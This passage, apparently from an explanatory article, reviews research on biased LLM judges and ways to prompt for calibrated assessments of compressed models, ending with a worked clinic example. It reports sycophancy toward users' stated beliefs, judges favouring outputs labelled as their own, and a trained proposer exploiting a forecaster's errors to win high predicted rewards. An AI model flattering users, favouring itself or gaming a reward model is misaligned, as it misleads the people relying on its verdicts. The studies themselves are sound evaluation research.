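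To investigate this, researchers could take copies of open models saved at different stages of training, show each copy many compression results with no information about the asker, state a requirement for each result, and count the wrong approvals. A bias already present after pretraining would suggest that it came from the source text, while one that appeared only after preference training would suggest that it came from the rewards. Repeating the test without the requirements would show when in training the models begin to apply lenient standards of their own.

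With spin, the favourable wording is already in the prompt, so training is needed only to explain why the model repeats it instead of checking it against the numbers. Publication bias could make the problem worse by exposing the model to more favourable papers, but a single misleading abstract is enough to cause it.

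## Tested ways to get calibrated assessments

The engineer can't retrain the language model, but can change the wording of the question, the information in the prompt and the form of the answer. Researchers have tested several such changes, though mostly on tasks other than judging compressed models.

Making a judge stricter may not make it better at telling good results from bad ones. The judge in the earlier example accepts 96% of good results and 75% of bad ones, a gap of 21 points. If a new prompt makes it accept 81% of good results and 60% of bad ones, it is stricter, but the gap is still 21 points. If the prompt instead makes it accept 90% of good results and 40% of bad ones, the gap grows to 50 points, and the engineer can learn much more from its verdict.

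The same distinction applies to scores. The average error measures how far a judge's scores are from human scores. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking matches the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Taking a point off each of the judge's scores changes the error but not the rank correlation.

### Asking instead of telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they state an opinion. GPT-5 wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The questions covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and none had a clear right answer. For each question, GPT-5 also wrote ten matching statements that asserted the claim or its opposite, either plainly or as something that "I" or "the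 user" believed or was convinced of.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the resulting 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on each of five behaviours: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, matching the user's preferences and seeking validation. The total could range from 0 to 15.

The paper reports that replies to statements scored 24 percentage points of the scale higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. That would be 3.6 points out of 15, but the median score was only 1, so the difference for a typical reply was probably smaller.

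Scores also rose as the user sounded surer. The published estimates imply that the odds of a higher score were about 2.4 times as high when the user stated a belief as when they made a plain statement. The word "convinced" raised the odds by only about another 10%. Writing "I" rather than "the user" raised them by about 25%.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. In one version, a separate model rewrote the statement as a question and passed the question to the answering model. In another, the answering model did the rewriting itself before replying. For comparison, they instead told the model to respond "without being sycophantic". The table shows their estimates as changes in the odds of a higher score, compared with a control prompt that only repeated the statement.

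| Change | Fall in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| A separate model rewrites the statement as a question | 81% |
| The answering model rewrites it as a question | 62% |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 46% |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the odds by about 21%, while telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered them by about 50% on the same first-person statements.

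The experiment's main weakness is that it scores how a reply treats the user, not whether the reply is right. If a user states that early risers are healthier and the model agrees, a grader may call this excessive agreement, even though the model could give the same answer to a user who only asked the question without agreeing with anyone. Some of the gap between questions and statements may come from the measure, so the benefit of rewriting may be smaller than it looks.

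*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, advises users to ask "Is X true?" rather than write "I believe X is true". It notes that the study covered only single messages on topics without a factually correct answer.

This method would leave "Is this reduction effective?" unchanged because it is already a question. But it is a leading question, since it mentions only the answer the engineer hopes for. Rewriting "I believe the loss is negligible" as "Is the loss negligible?" has the same problem, because it removes the belief but keeps the favourable word. "How large is the loss, and is it within 2 points?" contains neither. The advice to use neutral wording follows from the experiments on leading questions, but Dubois and colleagues did not compare leading questions with neutral ones.

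### Asking in both directions

An engineer who suspects a question is leading can ask the opposite question in a new conversation and distrust both verdicts if they conflict.

In the medical experiment by Yun and colleagues, most such conflicts would have occurred without any change of wording, so the engineer should ask each version several times. The engineer also has to compare the answers' conclusions, because checking how similar the answers look would not reveal the effect of the wording. Compared with asking the same question twice, opposite wordings lowered a standard measure of similarity in meaning by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the overlap in the abstracts cited by at most 0.04.

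Asking both ways cannot detect a favourable bias that stays the same under every wording.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) turned two-way questioning into a procedure for correcting answers. The model answers a question, considers a version with the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a fair answer and revises its first answer. The researchers tested this on eight open models, using questions about social stereotypes. On one benchmark, it reduced the difference between framings by 92% on average and the overall measure of bias by 93%.

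But the benchmark questions by design left out the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice was always "Unknown". A procedure that only made models more reluctant to commit to an answer would do well on this test. The engineer needs a verdict that is cautious when the evidence is weak and firm when it is strong, and the benchmark tested only for caution when evidence is weak.

### Hiding who made the result

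A judge may prefer its own work because the work is good, because it recognises the style, or because it is labelled as the judge's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of style. They had ten models judge selections of story constraints from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognise.

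When selections weren't labelled with the model that made them, judges no longer preferred their own. After adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness, they slightly favoured other models' selections. When selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

The effect of source labels varies widely. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text. But in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to a person or a language model changed several judges' agreement with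 it by less than 1%. Hiding the source also doesn't always make a judge stricter, since OpenAI's o3-mini agreed least when statements had no attribution, but Mistral's model agreed most when they had none.

None of these studies tested benchmark results, but the engineer loses nothing by leaving out names. The prompt can omit who compressed the model, how long it took and which company invented the method. It should keep facts about origin that affect the strength of the evidence, such as whether anyone used the test questions to tune the compression.

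### Describing the standard

When asked for just a score out of ten, models tend to use only the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared ratings for pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Two judges gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better answer a higher score only 50.1% of the time, partly because it often gave both the same score.

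A common remedy is a rubric, which lists the criteria or describes what each score means. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested rubrics by removing parts of the prompt. The full prompt contained criteria with a description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores on tasks such as reasoning and following instructions.

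| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing both did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so each partly compensates for the other's absence. A judge with neither has to supply its own standard, as a model does when the engineer asks only whether the compression is effective.

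Two methods are easy to copy. Describing just the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five, and averaging five scores from GPT-4o gave a higher correlation (0.666) than taking its single most likely score (0.635).

These correlations show that criteria help a judge separate good answers from bad ones. A judge given criteria could still score too favourably, because adding one point to every score wouldn't change the correlation.

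Other studies found that judges with rubrics can be too lenient or too strict. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), judges gave positive labels in 55.6% to 62.9% of cases, while people did so in 47.1%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges were stricter than human experts about whether answers met the criteria, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. *PRBench* (2025) had judges and experts mark each criterion as present or absent in answers to 101 professional tasks. Two of the three judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

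Longer instructions can also change the kind of mistake a judge makes without reducing the number of mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* gave ten models the correct answers to difficult questions and asked them to mark another model's answers. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were incorrect answers marked as correct. With detailed instructions and examples, that share fell to 52.4%, but accuracy hardly changed.

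In the same study, detailed prompts brought ratings of a sentence's toxicity closer to human ratings, but made almost no difference to ratings of whether it was positive or negative. People also disagreed more about toxicity. Describing the scale may therefore help most where its meaning is unclear, so it may help with "effective".

A clear rubric can still be wrong, so engineers should test one on a few results whose correct verdicts are already known. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but didn't make them agree more with people.

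For a compressed model, it is usually most useful to state the standard as a number. "Acceptable means a loss of at most 2 points" leaves less room for interpretation than "acceptable means a minor loss", and it lets the engineer check the verdict with the equivalence tests described earlier.

### Naming a baseline

Yamauchi and colleagues' reference answer is the closest thing to a tested baseline, but it is an ideal answer, whereas the engineer's baseline is the original model, which makes mistakes.

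An example from Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Language Models as AI Research World Models*, 2026) shows why the baseline matters. They predicted how changes to a training setup would affect the resulting model. One change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 on a measure of how well the model predicts text.

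But this setup already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, given a description of the existing setup but no past results, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. The case shows that a method can improve on one baseline and do worse than another, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a description helps.

The engineer may need more than one baseline. Comparing the compressed model with the original shows how much quality it lost. Comparing it with another model that fits in the same memory shows whether compression was the best choice. "Effective" could refer to either comparison, so the engineer has to specify which one in the request.

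### Asking for a harsh critic

Many users try to correct for flattery by telling the model to be brutal. Overton tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge* on 400 samples from a task in which models labelled the sentiment of texts and explained their answers. One judge, GPT-OSS 120B, rated four models' explanations on nine criteria. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair.

Scores fell on most criteria and became more spread out. Overton and the article's editor treat this as a sign of sharper judgment, but a wider spread helps only if it ranks the work more accurately, and the test included no human ratings to check that. The biggest fall was in the judge's coherence rating for its own model, GPT-OSS, which dropped from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5. That left GPT-OSS, which Overton describes as a high performer, well behind the other three models on coherence, although all four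 had been within 0.05 points of each other before.

A study with human ratings had a less encouraging result. In *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from 1 to 5. People had given the essays an average of 3.49 and the summaries 4.29. The study of programming comments with a similar title is a different paper.

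| | Essays, ordinary prompt | Essays, strict prompt | Summaries, ordinary prompt | Summaries, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.35 | 2.73 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Typical error | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 | 0.447 |

The strict prompt lowered the scores and increased the error but hardly changed the order. For the essays, almost all the extra error came from the general fall in scores. If we correct for the average difference between each prompt's scores and the human scores, the typical error is about 0.63 with the ordinary prompt and 0.62 with the strict one. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over six models.

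The judges in this experiment were already slightly harsher than people, so they had no favourable bias to correct. The strict prompt might have reduced the average error of an overly generous judge, but only by lowering scores in general, which would not help the engineer choose between two compressed models.

When a strict and a lenient judge exchanged scores and reasons over several rounds, their average essay score was 2.90, still well below the human average, and the rank correlation fell to 0.424. Two judges with the same neutral prompt did better than this pair, but not as well as a single neutral judge.

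Tone matters much less when the judge has an answer to check against. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the correct answers to questions in maths, science and general reasoning, then asked whether a student model had answered correctly. Telling the best judges to be strict, to be lenient or to play one of four other characters changed their accuracy by at most 0.55%. This suggests that a clear standard helps more than a harsh tone, though overall accuracy could stay the same if wrong rejections replaced wrong acceptances.

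A harshly critical model can still be useful for finding faults, provided that the engineer checks each one. Its overall verdict is unreliable, because a model that is too negative judges no better than one that flatters.

### Asking for a forecast

A forecast can prove right or wrong, unlike a verdict such as "effective". The engineer could ask how many points the compressed model will lose on a new test, or how likely it is to lose no more than 2, then run the test to see how good the forecast was.

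Models have only recently become useful for predicting which research ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even when they could look up papers.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on 2,653 real experiments. In one group of experiments, researchers trained a small model to imitate a stronger one at competition maths. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much accuracy would change, with an average error of 1.58 percentage points. When the prompt included the results of 180 earlier experiments, the error fell to 0.91 points and the rank correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.70.

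An error of 0.91 points is large compared with the engineer's drop of 1.2 points. Such a forecast could help decide which of several compressed models to test first, but it couldn't replace the test. A simple statistical method using the same 180 results had an error of 1.11 points, so the results themselves account for much of the improvement.

Past results also helped more than extra reasoning. In another group of experiments, Claude Opus 5 had a rank correlation of 0.89 at its lowest reasoning setting with past results, compared with 0.65 at its highest setting without them. Across 13 models, the weakest with past results beat the strongest without them. An engineer who has records of earlier compressions should include them in the prompt, failures included.

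Choosing the option with the best forecast creates a new problem. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes that would improve other language models. Running every proposed experiment would have cost too much, so GPT-6 Sol used 100 real results to predict the gain from each proposal, and the training rewarded proposals with high predicted gains.

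As training went on, the proposals increasingly exploited the forecaster's mistakes. When the researchers left the 100 results unchanged, GPT-6 Sol went from ranking 72% of pairs correctly to 37%, which is worse than guessing. In one case, it predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from a change that caused a loss of 1.46, on a scale adjusted for each task's normal variation. Proposals of this kind rose from 30% to 79% of the training proposals for the model family concerned.

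The remedy was to run a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and add their real results to the prompt. GPT-6 Sol's predictions were then much less inflated, and it still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at the end. Checking the proposals with the highest predictions worked better than checking the same number chosen at random. The trained model's proposals also produced larger real gains on average than GPT-6 Sol's own.

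The engineer faces a small version of this problem when asking for forecasts for 20 compressed models and choosing the model with the best one. That forecast is probably too high, because a model is more likely to rank first if its forecast is an overestimate. The engineer should test that model first and add the result to the next prompt.

Lin and colleagues measured rankings and the gap between predicted and real gains. They did not ask for probabilities, so their results don't show whether events to which a model assigns a 75% probability happen 75% of the time.

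### Scoring forecasts

The engineer can grade a set of forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose the engineer asks how likely each of five compressed models is to pass the clinic's test, and three of them pass.

| Model | Outcome | Varied forecasts | Same forecasts, halved | 90% for every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
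| A | Pass | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| B | Pass | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| C | Fail | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| D | Pass | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| E | Fail | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Brier score | | 0.148 | 0.257 | 0.330 |

The varied forecasts score (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.148. Giving every model a 90% chance, which is like calling them all "highly effective", scores much worse. Halving the varied forecasts, which imitates a harsh critic, keeps the five models in the same order but makes the score worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

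The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of passing is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 90% has a worse expected score of 0.25.

Five forecasts are far too few to judge a model by. Two-thirds of the total in the varied column comes from one mistake, on model C. An engineer would need at least dozens of cases, and should compare the model's score with that of a simple rule, such as always forecasting the past pass rate.

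### A request for the engineer's case

The request below puts these methods together. The clinic's limits, the drug-dose results and the memory figures are new details invented for the example.

> A clinic wants to use a language model to answer staff questions about medicines and medical history, and is choosing between an original model and a compressed version. Both answered the same 1,000 questions, which nobody had used to tune the compression. The original got 924 right and the compressed version got 912. The compressed version missed 39 questions that the original got right, and got 27 right that the original missed. Among the 120 questions about drug doses, those numbers were 9 and 2. The original needs 16 GB of memory and the compressed version needs 6 GB. The clinic's computers have 8 GB, so it would need new ones to run the original. Before the test, the clinic decided that it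 could accept a loss of at most 2 percentage points, both overall and on drug doses. First calculate the change in accuracy and a 90% interval, overall and for drug doses, and the growth in errors. Then say whether the evidence shows that each limit is met, shows that it is broken, or leaves it undecided. Give the probability that the compressed version will score no more than 2 points below the original on 1,000 new questions of the same kind. Only then give a verdict, and say what further evidence could change it.

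The request doesn't say who compressed the model or what answer anyone hopes for. It also avoids "effective", "negligible" and "serious". A well-calibrated answer could look like this:

> Overall, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 0.1. Errors rose from 76 to 88, or 16%. On drug doses, accuracy fell by 5.8 points, with a rough interval from a fall of 10.3 to a fall of 1.4, because only 11 answers changed. The test doesn't settle whether either loss is within the limit of 2 points, but the overall loss probably is and the loss on drug doses probably isn't. There is about a 75% chance that the compressed version will score no more than 2 points below the original on 1,000 new questions. The memory saving would let the clinic use its existing computers, but on this evidence it should not use the compressed version for questions about drug doses.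 A larger test of those questions or a pharmacist's review of the nine lost answers could change this verdict.

The 75% comes from the same figures as the interval. The overall result has a standard error of 0.81 points, and a new test of the same size would add the same amount of uncertainty. Together they give a standard error of about 1.15 points around an expected loss of 1.2 points, so the chance of a loss no larger than 2 points is roughly 75%.

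By Singh's formula, the clinic would need a much larger test, with about 1,400 dose questions, to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points, even if compression did no harm to those answers.

The evidence for each part of the request differs.

| Part of the request | Tested or reasoned |
|---|---|
| Asks a question instead of stating a belief | Tested on everyday and medical topics, using a sycophancy score |
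| Leaves out who made the model | Tested on texts and story constraints |
| Describes what counts as acceptable | Tested on general tasks. Using a numerical limit is reasoned |
| Names the original model as the baseline | Reasoned. The nearest test used ideal reference answers |
| Gives the questions lost and gained | Reasoned from the statistics of paired tests |
| States the purpose and the memory saving | Reasoned from the meaning of "effective" |
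| Asks for a probability | Tested on biological hypotheses, with mixed results. Tests on machine-learning experiments asked for gains instead |
| Asks for the numbers before the verdict | Tested, with little benefit when the criteria are clear |

Yamauchi and colleagues provide the evidence for the last row. When GPT-4o had neither criteria nor a reference answer, reasoning before scoring raised its correlation with human judgments from 0.422 to 0.487. When it had both, reasoning made almost no difference (0.664 without it, 0.666 with it). Asking for the numbers first is useful mainly because the engineer can check them.

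Nobody has tested the whole request, but the engineer can test it by changing the counts. With 16 questions lost and 4 gained, the totals stay the same, and the correct answer is that the evidence shows the overall limit is met. With 60 lost and 10 gained, the compressed version gets 874 right, and the correct answer is that the limit is broken. If the model gives the same assessment of the overall limit in all three cases, it is not using the evidence, even if its answer sounds careful.
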